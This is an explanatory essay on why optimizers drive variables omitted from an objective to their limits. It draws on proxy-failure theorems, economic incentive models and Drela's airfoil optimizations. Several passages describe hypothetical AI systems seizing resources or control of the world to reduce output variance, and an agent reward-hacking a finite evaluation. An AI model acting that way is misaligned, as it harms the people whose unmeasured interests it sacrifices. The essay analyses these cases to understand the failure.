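# Why optimizers push unmodeled variables to extremes: evidence from engineering design and its bearing on AI objectives

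## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Mathematical optimization is the search for the choice that makes one quantity, the objective, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to shape wings and size beams, and much of machine learning consists of it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that can change n variables but whose objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

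Russell was replying in an Edge.org discussion to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay in which Lanier (2014) described the fear of intelligent machines as a kind of religious mythology. Lanier argued that the danger lies in whatever device acts on the physical world, such as a cheap killer drone, whether or not an algorithm steers it. Russell's claim is about search and does not require a machine with a mind or bad intentions, so it applies equally to a program that trims material from a beam. The claim can be tested outside AI because aeronautical engineers have run optimizers on incomplete objectives since the 1970s and have published the resulting shapes.

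### The vocabulary of optimization

Someone who wants to be healthier buys a step counter and decides to walk as many steps a day as possible. The daily step count is the objective. Work takes up eight hours, which leaves 16 to divide among walking, sleep and everything else. That limit is a constraint, and the feasible set contains every way of dividing the 16 hours. Fixing two of the three amounts also fixes the third, so the problem has two degrees of freedom, meaning two quantities that the optimizer can change independently.

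At 6,000 steps an hour, a day with eight hours of sleep and two hours for everything else leaves time for 36,000 steps. A day with no sleep and no meals leaves time for 96,000, so an optimizer maximizing only steps would choose that day.

Steps were a proxy for health. A proxy is an objective that represents what the designer cares about but matches it only in part. True utility means everything the designer cares about, written down or not. Sleep is an unmodeled variable here. The objective doesn't penalize sleep, but sleep falls to zero because it draws on the same 16 hours as walking. The color of the walker's shoes is also missing from the objective, but it takes no time away from walking, so changing it would not add steps. This is one reason for the "often" in Russell's sentence. A theorem published in 2020 gives exact conditions under which the omitted variables do end up at their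 limits.

Russell's claim is about proxies that omit some of what matters, but proxies can go wrong in other ways. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes proxies that omit something from those that include everything that matters but combine it too simply, such as one that adds steps to hours of sleep without weighting them by how much each is worth. Neth also describes proxies that share no ingredient with true utility but tend to rise and fall with it, as gym visits might with fitness.

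Engineers use nearly the same vocabulary. Martins and Ning, in their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022), define an optimization problem by its design variables, objective and constraints, and call the feasible set the feasible region. They also note that when a designer removes a constraint, the feasible region grows or stays the same, so the best value of the objective improves or stays the same. A designer who forgets a constraint will therefore see a score at least as good as the correct one, and often better, and can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

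The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in the post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that Russell's claim about extremes is not obviously true when the objective asks only for an ordinary value. Armstrong imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional production, 15 by efficient production, 10,000 by controlling the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by converting the whole universe. An AI that maximizes widgets would choose to convert the universe, but an AI with a target of exactly 15 would seem to need nothing beyond efficient production.

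Armstrong's answer is that output varies by chance. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the AI minimize the expected squared miss:

E[(v − 15)²] = Var(v) + (E[v] − 15)²

Efficient production brings the second term to zero, but the AI can keep shrinking the first term, the variance, by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The modest target therefore pushes the AI to make the number of widgets more reliable instead of larger. This thought experiment assumes that the AI has the means to gain such control and that nothing in its objective penalizes the effort. It does show that a moderate target is not enough, by itself, to keep everything else moderate.

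### Three kinds of omission

"Unmodeled" covers three different situations, and the evidence from engineering does not bear equally on all of them.

The objective may omit a quantity that the designer values. Mark Drela, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, had this problem when he tried to improve the wing section of Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) set the optimizer to minimize only drag. It strongly changed the wing's pitching moment, its tendency to twist nose-down, in a direction that would have made the structure much heavier. Weight matters a great deal when a cyclist supplies the power, but the objective did not include it. Drela had to add a constraint that held the pitching moment at its original value.

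In other cases, the objective contains the right quantity, but the optimizer evaluates it under too few conditions of use. Low drag is useful across a range of flight speeds, for example, but the objective may include only one. Drela's optimized airfoils improved mostly near the conditions in the objective and often did worse elsewhere.

The calculation may instead leave out a fact about the world. An engineer may have the right goal, say the lightest column that will carry a given load, and the right figure for the load. But if the calculation treats the column as perfectly straight, the optimizer can choose a design that depends on perfect straightness, which no factory can deliver. Martins and Ning give a cruder case. If a weight calculation sets no lower bound on thickness, an optimizer will make the thickness negative because that makes the weight negative.

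Only the missing value fits Russell's wording directly. The optimizer does not choose how fast the pilot will fly or how crooked the column will be, so it cannot push either to an extreme. But it can change how badly the design responds to another speed or to a slight bend. To count such cases as evidence for Russell's claim, we have to treat "drag at the other speed" or "strength when slightly bent" as the variable that the objective omits. This departs from his wording, but it is reasonable because designers care about both.

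Most of the engineering evidence concerns missing conditions of use and missing facts about the world, while the worry about AI is mostly about missing human values, which a designer may be unable to add. An engineer who forgot a flight speed can rerun the same program at that speed, and one who forgot that columns bend can measure some columns. Someone who left out part of what people value may have nothing comparable to measure, since, as Neth observes, people often adopt a proxy because the real thing is hard to measure.

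The division is not clean. Drela's heavy wing involved a missing value, and an AI system can meet conditions that its training never covered. The engineers also did not always know in advance what they had left out. Drela needed several attempts to find a suitable set of constraints, and concluded that a designer cannot know the right objective and constraints at the start without long experience of closely related problems. Drela blamed the problem as posed, since the optimizer had solved that problem correctly. Martins and Ning use an old phrase for this, the "right answer to the wrong question". A designer who sees a bad airfoil on a screen has lost some computer time and can try again, but an AI system already in use may not allow a second try.

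### Airfoils and operating points

The clearest engineering evidence comes from wings, and following it takes a few terms.

An airfoil is the outline that appears when one slices through a wing from front to back. The distance from its front edge to its rear edge is the chord, and its tilt relative to the oncoming air is the angle of attack. Lift is the force at right angles to the oncoming air. Drag is the force along it. Engineers usually state both as coefficients, which for an airfoil are

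C_l = L′ / (½ρV²c) and C_d = D′ / (½ρV²c)

where L′ and D′ are the lift and drag on each unit of the wing's length, ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed and c is the chord. The division removes most of the effect of size, speed and air density, and leaves mainly the effect of the shape and its angle of attack. The university textbook chapter *Aerodynamics of Airfoil Sections* has a helpful illustration. A lift of 900 newtons and a drag of 30 describe one particular wing. A lift coefficient of 0.6 and a drag coefficient of 0.02 allow a comparison with wings of any size. The pitching moment has a coefficient too, and a negative value means a nose-down twist.

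A coefficient measured at one speed does not apply at every speed. NASA's *Lift Coefficient* guide warns against measuring a coefficient at 200 miles per hour and using it at twice the speed of sound, because fast-moving air compresses and the physics changes. The relevant number is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. NASA's *Beginner's Guide to Compressible Aerodynamics* calls flight near Mach 1 transonic, slower flight subsonic, and faster flight supersonic.

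A shock wave is a very thin region in which the pressure, temperature and density of the air change almost at once. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, shocks can appear anywhere on an aircraft where the local flow exceeds Mach 1. Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so a wing can carry a shock while the aircraft flies well below the speed of sound. A strong shock can make the air behind it separate from the surface, and drag then climbs steeply. *Aerodynamics of Airfoils (2)*, another textbook chapter, calls this effect drag divergence. Designers of fast subsonic aircraft try to weaken the shock or delay it to a higher speed.

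An operating point is one condition of use at which an engineer evaluates a design. One of Drela's transonic airfoils had an operating point of Mach 0.74 and a lift coefficient of 0.733. The Daedalus airfoil had one at a lift coefficient of 1.25, although Drela expected the aircraft to fly anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5. Single-point optimization improves a design at only one operating point. Off-design performance is how the design behaves at all other operating points, and Drela regards it as part of almost every trade-off in aerodynamic design.

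Drela let the optimizer alter an airfoil by adding waves of different lengths to its surface, and the height of each wave was one degree of freedom. With a handful of waves, the optimizer can adjust only the broad outline. With about 100, it can produce practically any airfoil, including one with small bumps in specific places.

These terms let us test Russell's claim by asking four questions. The first is when an omitted variable goes to an extreme and when it does not. The second is what engineers saw when they optimized wings and columns with something missing from the model. The third is which of their remedies worked, from adding operating points to reducing degrees of freedom, and what drawbacks those remedies had. The last and hardest is how much of that experience helps with an AI system whose designers may be unable to name what they left out.

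## How leaving something out of the objective drives it to a limit

Changing a variable left out of the objective does not directly change the score. An optimizer pushes such a variable up or down only because of its effect on the variables in the objective.

Suppose an objective rewards some variables, x, and ignores another variable, z. Let c(x, z) be the amount by which a design exceeds the available resources, so that the feasible set contains every design with c(x, z) ≤ 0. For each fixed value of z, the optimizer can adjust x to reach some best score, V(z). A small change in z then alters the best score at the rate

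dV/dz = −λ · ∂c/∂z

The factor ∂c/∂z is the amount of resource that one more unit of z uses. The factor λ, which economists call a shadow price, is how much one more unit of resource would improve the score. λ is positive as long as the rewarded variables could use more resource. Which way z moves then depends only on whether raising z uses resource, frees it, or does neither.

### Competing, helping and unconnected variables

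In the step-counter example, sleep competes with walking for the same 16 hours. Each extra hour of sleep takes away an hour of walking, worth 6,000 steps, so dV/dz is −6,000 no matter how long the walker already sleeps. Cutting the last hour of sleep therefore adds as many steps as cutting the first, and the cutting stops only when sleep reaches zero.

A real walker slows down when tired, so sleep can increase the step count. Suppose the walker's pace is 1,200 steps an hour for every hour slept, up to the full 6,000 after five hours. The walker now takes the most steps, 66,000, by sleeping five hours and walking eleven. The optimizer would raise sleep from zero to five hours but no further, even if the walker needed eight to stay healthy, because more sleep would take time from walking without increasing the pace.

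Sometimes increasing an omitted variable keeps helping the objective. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent takes a sequence of actions that require resources and may produce more of them. They argue that under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents tend to seize all available resources. The agent's goal need not mention resources or involve hostility. If other people were using those resources, whatever they were using them for becomes a competing variable and shrinks.

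The color of the walker's shoes doesn't use or save any time, so ∂c/∂z is zero and every color gives the same score. A search method that follows the slope of the score leaves an unconnected variable like this where it began. A method that tries random changes lets it drift, and it could reach an extreme, but only by chance.

Economists had already drawn these distinctions for people whose pay depends on measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered teachers who earn a bonus when students do well on a test that covers basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If time spent on basic skills makes it harder for the teacher to work on higher-order thinking, the bonus draws effort away from higher-order thinking. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, the bonus increases effort on both. If teaching one doesn't affect how hard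 it is to teach the other, the bonus doesn't change the effort spent on higher-order thinking.

In another of their models, a home-remodeling contractor divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. How burdensome the work is to the contractor depends only on the total effort, so the two tasks compete completely. Any bonus for timeliness, however small, reduces the effort spent on courtesy and detail to zero. With no bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. If the tasks competed less, a small bonus would shift only some of the effort.

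*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom's Nobel lecture (2018), suggests that competition of this kind was likely one of several causes of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP pushed its exploration arm for measurable results, while safety was harder to monitor.

An omitted variable can also get too little effort without falling to zero. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. An evaluation rewards only some of those qualities, but the agent's behavior also reflects, to some degree, what its designer values. Suppose two equally valuable qualities each grow with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one. If the evaluation and the designer's values each account for half of the agent's behavior, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the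 effort instead of 50%. If the evaluation accounts for 90%, the unmeasured quality gets about 1%.

In this example the unmeasured quality never reaches zero, because with a square root the first bit of effort has an enormous return. When that return is only modest, the agent may abandon the quality altogether. Wang and Huang also note that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a measured one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence.

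### Why every omitted attribute falls to its lower bound

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which every attribute left out of the objective competes for resources with those included. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, each of which is the level of an attribute that a person cares about. The person's true utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. So does a cost function, C(s), which represents the use of resources, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i.

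The person gives an AI a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The AI changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. All the functions are continuous, so a small change in the state never causes a jump in cost or utility. The model does not specify how the AI searches.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, then every omitted attribute k is at its lower bound there (s*_k = b_k).

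To prove it, suppose that some omitted attribute k settled above its lower bound.

1. The AI could reduce k by a small amount ε and still be above the bound.
2. Cost rises with every attribute, so this reduction would leave some resource unused.
3. Cost is continuous, so the AI could then raise one of the proxy's own attributes, j, by some small amount δ and stay within the constraint.
4. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so the new state would have a higher proxy score than s*.

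But s* was supposed to have the highest possible proxy score. The contradiction means that no omitted attribute can settle above its lower bound.

Rohin Shah welcomed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, as a formal version of several familiar ideas, including Russell's claim about extreme values. He wrote that the AI will take any resources that were supporting the forgotten attribute and use them elsewhere.

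The proof never mentions true utility, so the theorem is very general. Neth points out that it covers even a proxy that has no ingredient in common with true utility and merely tends to rise and fall with it. But for the same reason, the proof can't establish that anyone ends up worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". The theorem also covers only where the process ends. Without further assumptions about the AI's path, it doesn't show how quickly the omitted attributes fall.

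### A recommender that ignores diversity and well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (R), the quality of engagement (Q), the diversity of the content (D) and the well-being of the community (W). True utility is the sum, R + Q + D + W. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by the constraint

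R² + Q² + D² + W² ≤ 100

Assume that no attribute can fall below zero. Because of the squares, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. Raising revenue from 0 to 1 uses one unit of the 100, while raising it from 4 to 5 uses nine. The best feasible state therefore spreads the resource evenly, with 5 of each attribute and a true utility of 20.

Revenue is easy to measure, diversity is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use R + Q as their proxy. Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement each at 4, and diversity and well-being each at 5. The table shows one path the AI might take.

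| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting state uses only 82 of the 100 units. The AI first puts the other 18 into revenue and engagement, and true utility rises to its maximum. After that, the proxy can rise only if diversity and well-being fall. Giving up a small amount of diversity initially yields about the same amount of revenue and engagement, but only about a seventh as much by the time diversity and well-being have fallen to 1. The AI continues because the proxy includes the gain but not the loss. The final step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes 2 from everything else.

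The decline from 20 to 14.1 is overoptimization, which means improving a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. The four attributes play identical roles in the formulas, so any two the designers chose would lead to a true utility of 14.1. A proxy with three of the attributes would end at 17.3, and a proxy with only one would end at 10.

Now suppose the service starts with 3 of each attribute, for a true utility of 12. The AI again drives diversity and well-being to zero and ends at 14.1, but this time true utility increases because the starting state used only 36 of the 100 units and the AI uses all of them. Whether the designers gain or lose therefore depends on how good the starting state was.

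### What "arbitrarily costly" means

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions that would guarantee harm. Their Theorem 2 uses compact sets, which in a space of this kind are sets that include their boundary and do not extend to infinity in any direction. A disk with its edge is compact, but the region above a straight line is not, because it extends upward forever.

The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, requires that for every u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u form a compact set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must therefore either violate the constraint or bring true utility below u. The condition does not involve the lower bounds on the attributes.

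By Theorem 2, compactness holds if and only if the following condition does. For any utility level u, however low, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if the lower bound of k is below B, optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or less.

The argument that Compactness leads to harm extends the proof of Theorem 1. The feasible states with a true utility of at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Starting from that state, the AI can reduce k a little further, provided that k's lower bound leaves room, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a true utility of at least u. An AI that maximizes the proxy must eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and from then on true utility is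 below u.

The recommender can't illustrate this, because squaring makes a diversity of −5 as expensive as a diversity of 5, and so pushing diversity below zero would free nothing. Neth has a two-attribute example that works better. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If beauty can't fall below 0, the AI ends with beauty at 0, happiness at about 4.25 and a true utility of about 4.25. A bound of −10 raises happiness only to 4.32 and lowers true utility to about −5.7. With a bound of −100, happiness is still about 4.32, but true utility is about −95.7. Happiness can't exceed 4.32 under this constraint, but the AI will give up any amount of beauty to get slightly closer to that limit.

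An incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily harmful in the sense that, for any level of disaster, the attributes could have a lower bound that permits it. The theorem does not imply unlimited damage once those bounds are fixed. If beauty can't fall below 0, true utility ends at 4.25 however long the AI continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the sequence of states "will be unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true only if the attributes can get unboundedly bad.

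Compactness is easiest to understand as a form of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. They prove that Compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity declines toward zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of a further unit never falls below some fixed minimum. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The happiness example satisfies Compactness even though it violates the minimum-cost condition, since a unit of beauty costs almost nothing when beauty is very low.

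Without diminishing returns, neglecting a variable can be the right policy. Neth gives a case in which true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Moving one unit of resource from x to y always loses one point of true utility and gains two. The AI drives x to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 requires, and this is also the best state for the designer.

### Neth's two balance conditions

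Neth argues that Compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy does no harm. The recommender satisfies it, yet true utility rose from 12 to 14.1 for the service that started with 3 of each attribute. In the happiness example, true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 in a world that starts with 2 of each attribute, because beauty reaches its lower bound before its loss cancels the gains.

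Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose that nothing can be worse than 0. Then every feasible state has a true utility of at least 0, including states in which some attribute falls toward minus infinity. The set of these states is unbounded, so it is not compact. Yet a proxy can still fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth applies an S-shaped function to happiness plus beauty, which squeezes every utility into the range between 0 and 1 but leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The true utility of a world that starts with 3 of each attribute now falls from 0.998 to 0.986 instead of from 6 to 4.25. The world passes through the same states as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

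Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Optimizing the proxy leaves all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds, so it can't reach a best state. The recommender meets this condition because its best state has diversity and well-being at 5. Optimizing the proxy therefore misses the maximum of 20 from any starting point, though it can still raise true utility, as it did for the service that began at 12.

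Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute start above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that the outcome is worse than the starting state.

Setting diversity to zero and making everything else as good as possible tests whether Actual Balance holds for the recommender. The other three attributes then share the resource at 5.77 each, for a true utility of 17.3. The service that started at 18 was above that, so Actual Balance holds and a loss was certain. The service that started at 12 was below it, so Actual Balance fails and a loss was not guaranteed, and its utility in fact rose.

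Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. A service that starts with 4 of each attribute has a true utility of 16, which is below 17.3, so the condition fails. Its true utility still falls to 14.1. This happens because the condition is based on only one omitted attribute reaching its lower bound, while the AI drives all of them there. In this example, any starting utility between 14.1 and 17.3 leads to a loss even though the condition fails.

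Both conditions require weaker assumptions about utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states compare with the starting state. Neither changes when the S-shaped function compresses the utility scale.

It still matters how low an omitted attribute can go. If Compactness holds, the feasible states that are at least as good as the start form a bounded set, so each attribute has a lowest level within that set. If an omitted attribute can fall below that level, every state in which it reaches its lower bound is worse than the start, as Actual Balance requires. In the happiness example, a world that starts with 2 of each attribute fails Actual Balance when beauty can't go below 0 and meets it when beauty can fall to −10. Theorem 2 and Actual Balance therefore agree about worlds in which things can get bad enough,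 and Actual Balance also covers worlds with a limit on how bad things can get.

Neth argues informally that Actual Balance is true of the real world, because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason why things are as they are. For example, a university department that measures its success by counting publications might gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the department already publishes significant work, no number of trivial papers would make up for losing all of it. This argument is plausible for an institution that works tolerably well, but for one that wastes most of its resources, like the recommender that started at 12, even a crude proxy may be an improvement.

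Neth also measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility that the proxy leads to. For the recommender it is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9, from any starting point. Actual proxy loss is the starting utility minus the final one. It is about 3.9 for the service that started at 18 and about −2.1, a gain, for the one that started at 12. The ideal loss indicates how much effort a better objective would be worth. If discovering and optimizing true utility would use up less than 5.9 points of utility, the designers should do that instead of using the proxy.

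All of these results assume that the proxy leaves out some attributes and that nothing happens by chance, although Neth sketches an extension to uncertainty. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first limitation by modeling proxies that depend on every attribute and can still lead to catastrophe.

### Objectives that ask for an ordinary value

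Theorem 1 also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the proxy, which isn't true of an objective with a target. Once the widget-making AI in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* reaches its target of exactly 15, taking resources from an omitted attribute to make a sixteenth widget would lower the score, so step 4 of the proof fails. In a world without chance, the omitted attributes would then be unconnected to the objective, and nothing would push them to their limits.

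The variance in Armstrong's formula restores the missing assumption, because the objective then always rewards more reliability.

Suppose the factory averages 15 widgets with variance 4/(1 + n), where n is the number of spare machines. The expected penalty is 4 with no spare machines, 1 with 3, and 0.04 with 99. Each additional machine reduces the penalty, but no number of machines reduces it to zero. If the objective doesn't penalize building machines, the AI does best by building as many as its resources allow. The proof of Theorem 1 then applies to everything that competes with spare machines for those resources, even though the factory still averages only 15 widgets.

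The same pressure exists even if the objective does not square the miss. Armstrong notes that an objective with a target of 15 must peak at 15, and that the curve around that peak penalizes spread. Replacing the exact target with a range, such as 20 to 30 widgets, weakens the pressure but may not remove it. The AI can still raise its score by reducing the chance that output falls outside the range, until that chance reaches zero.

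Including resource use in the penalty creates a stopping point. If each spare machine adds 0.01 to the penalty, the best number is 19, because a twentieth would add more than it removed. But the designer has to know that the penalty must count machines and every other means of reducing variance.

How far the pressure to reduce variance goes depends on what the AI can do. A commenter on *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argued that almost any goal brings some of this pressure, because a rival AI, company or state might take over the world and interfere. The commenter had in mind an AI that could take over the world itself. A program that controls only the machines in one factory has the same incentive to make its output reliable, but it can't act on that incentive beyond the factory.

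## Airfoils optimized for a single flight condition

Airflow over the wing determines whether low drag at one flight condition conflicts with low drag at another, so no theorem about proxies can settle the question in advance. Drela calculated the answer for two airfoils, one from a human-powered aircraft and one that engineers use as a test case for flight near the speed of sound. When the objective included only one flight condition, the optimizer greatly reduced drag at that condition but made the airfoil worse at many others.

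In the 1970s, the cost of computing limited engineers to a few degrees of freedom. By the 1990s, new methods could handle hundreds. Drela found that the difficulties and surprises increased with the number of degrees of freedom, even though the added freedom seemed at first to allow truly optimal designs.

### How the optimizer reshaped an airfoil

The waves that the optimizer added to an airfoil follow a simple formula. Let s measure the position along the upper or lower surface, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. The waves move the surface outward at each position by

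Δn(s) = Σ G_k · (1/k) · sin(kπs)

where the sum runs over the waves k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and G_k sets the strength of each. The first wave is a single swelling along the whole surface. The twentieth consists of 20 alternating humps and hollows, each a twentieth of the surface long.

The program MSES calculated the airflow around each shape and how the drag would respond to a small change in each wave. A second program, LINDOP, used those responses to choose the next change. Drela repeated the cycle until the drag coefficient stopped falling, to within 0.00005.

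### The Daedalus airfoil at one lift coefficient

The first starting point was the DAE-11, which Drela had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. It was a second-generation design, and flight tests had partly confirmed the performance of its predecessors. An optimizer would therefore have to improve on the work of an expert who already knew the problem well.

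Drela first asked for minimum drag at a fixed lift, with 40 waves and no restrictions on shape. The airfoil soon became very thin and its trailing edge folded inward, so nobody could have built it. The objective contained only drag and left out thickness, although a wing must be deep enough to hold its spars, the beams that carry the load. Of all the runs, this one came closest to the extreme values Russell describes, because nothing stopped the thickness from shrinking.

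The result did not surprise Drela, who arrived at these constraints by trial and error.

| Quantity | Fixed value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient | 1.25 | Sets the operating point |
| Pitching-moment coefficient | −0.133 | Keeps the wing structure light |
| Thickness at 33% of the chord | 12.8% of the chord | Leaves room for a spar |
| Thickness at 90% of the chord | 1.4% of the chord | Leaves room for a spar |
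| Trailing-edge angle | 6.25° | Keeps the rear edge buildable |
| Leading-edge angle | 180° | Prevents a sharp, chisel-like nose |

The angles, thicknesses and pitching moment were fixed at the DAE-11's values. Each of these five constraints removed one degree of freedom, so a run with 45 waves had 40 left.

Drela ran the constrained problem with 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees of freedom. Each increase reduced the drag by less than the one before, and the shape also converged, which suggests that the last run came close to the true solution. The printed drag coefficients are 0.0994 for the DAE-11 and 0.0836 for the optimized airfoil. The stated reduction is 13%, but those coefficients give 15.9%. Both coefficients are probably ten times too large, because the accompanying chart runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100. Either percentage is a big improvement over an airfoil that an expert had already refined.

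The gain disappeared away from the chosen lift coefficient of 1.25. Daedalus needed to fly at lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5, and Drela calculated each airfoil's drag polar, a curve that shows its drag at every lift coefficient. With more degrees of freedom, the dip in drag at 1.25 became deeper but narrower, so the airfoils became worse for a pilot even as their scores improved. With 40 degrees of freedom, the dip was a sharp spike, and the new airfoil had less drag than the old one over only a very narrow range of lift.

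### Why a bump helps at one lift and hurts at others

The optimizer had raised a small bump on the upper surface. The bump's effect depends on the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the wing, slowed by friction. On a slow aircraft this layer starts out laminar, meaning it flows smoothly with little mixing.

1. Farther back on the wing, the pressure rises in the direction of flow. The slow laminar layer can't push against it for long, so it detaches and passes over a pocket of nearly still air.
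2. The detached layer then becomes turbulent, a change that engineers call transition. Turbulence mixes the still air into the flow, and the layer reattaches to the wing behind the pocket. The pocket is a separation bubble, and the mixing costs drag.
3. The bump fills the pocket. It rises just far enough to touch the detached layer where transition happens, and the layer reattaches there with little mixing.

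The bubble moves when the lift changes, but the bump does not. At lower lift, the air is still laminar when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a larger bubble than a plain surface would have produced. At higher lift, transition jumps ahead of the bump much sooner than it otherwise would. Friction on the surface then rises quickly, the boundary layer behind it thickens, and the wing soon stalls, losing lift because the air no longer follows its surface.

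This failure occurred because the objective included drag only at a lift coefficient of 1.25 and omitted the other conditions in which the airfoil would be used. Extra degrees of freedom did harm because they allowed a narrow bump that fit one bubble closely, which can save much drag at that condition and do much damage at others. A broad swelling can't fit a bubble closely enough to have much of either effect.

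Drela also argues that poor airfoils vastly outnumber good ones, so if a designer ignores off-design performance, chance alone will almost certainly make it poor. This holds even when improving performance at the design condition does not require worsening it elsewhere. An expert's airfoil already performs well at many conditions, and nearly any large change made for some other reason is likely to spoil that. Both this problem and a direct trade-off affected the Daedalus airfoil, where the bump that reduced drag at one lift increased it at others.

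### Two and six operating points

The obvious repair was to include more of the flight range. Drela replaced the objective with a weighted average of drag at its two ends:

F = ⅓ · C_D(at lift 1.0) + ⅔ · C_D(at lift 1.5)

The heavier weight on 1.5 kept the optimizer from sacrificing the upper end of the range, which mattered more. Under this objective, a reduction of 0.0002 at the upper end offsets an increase of up to 0.0004 at the lower end. An increase at 1.25, the condition in the first run, does not affect the objective.

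The optimizer now needed about 60 degrees of freedom to approach its best score. It produced two bumps, one at the bubble's location for each lift, and both were less pronounced than the earlier single bump. The drag curve dipped at both conditions, with a significant penalty away from them. Drela judged the airfoil better than the one-point design but still worse in practice than the DAE-11.

A third objective used lift coefficients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, with weights of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 out of 45. The range extended slightly beyond the expected flight range for margin. This time the optimizer used 90 degrees of freedom and made six bumps with small valleys between them. At lift coefficients halfway between the chosen ones, the air had to reattach in a valley, with the usual mixing and drag. The resulting curve was still scalloped, but the scallops were much shallower than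 before.

Drela thought that not even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen the six bumps, and wrote of the optimizer's "almost devious cleverness". In hindsight, each bump had a plain physical explanation. The six-point airfoil seemed to have slightly less drag than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the lift range, assuming that more operating points would smooth the bumps away.

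Other defects had nothing to do with the choice of lifts. The trailing edge curved strongly, the upper surface had a hollow at about 70% of the chord, and the curve of the lower surface changed direction in places. Any of these would have been hard for builders of human-powered aircraft to make. The optimization problem had left out ease of construction from the start, but no one could tell which constraints would protect it until the optimizer produced these features. Drela concluded that the designer would probably have to write a new problem with new constraints and solve it again. Airfoil design was still trial and error, but the designer now adjusted the problem statement instead of the shape.

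The six-point airfoil was also slightly rough over most of its surface. The roughness showed up in the pressures calculated without friction, but it had almost no effect on drag. It was an unconnected variable, like the color of the walker's shoes. The optimizer gained nothing by adding or removing roughness, so the roughness stayed small and irregular instead of growing to some limit. Drela reports that optimized shapes are usually "noisy" in this way and that someone usually has to smooth them afterward.

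The six-point problem has since become a standard test. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) used it to check a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of airfoils, with 18 shape variables and minor changes to the problem, such as letting the aircraft's speed vary with the lift coefficient. The optimizer took about seven seconds on a laptop to turn a symmetrical airfoil into one quite similar to the DAE-11 in shape and performance. With so few variables, the optimizer probably could not have formed six narrow bumps.

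Even this well-behaved result had a flaw, a slight hollow in the airfoil's lower surface at about 15% of the chord, where the DAE-11 is flatter. Sharpe and Hansman point out that Daedalus was covered in thin, shrunken Mylar film, which would have lifted away from a hollow rib and left a bubble of air. The calculation left out this behavior and used the drawn outline, which the wing's skin would not have followed on this aircraft.

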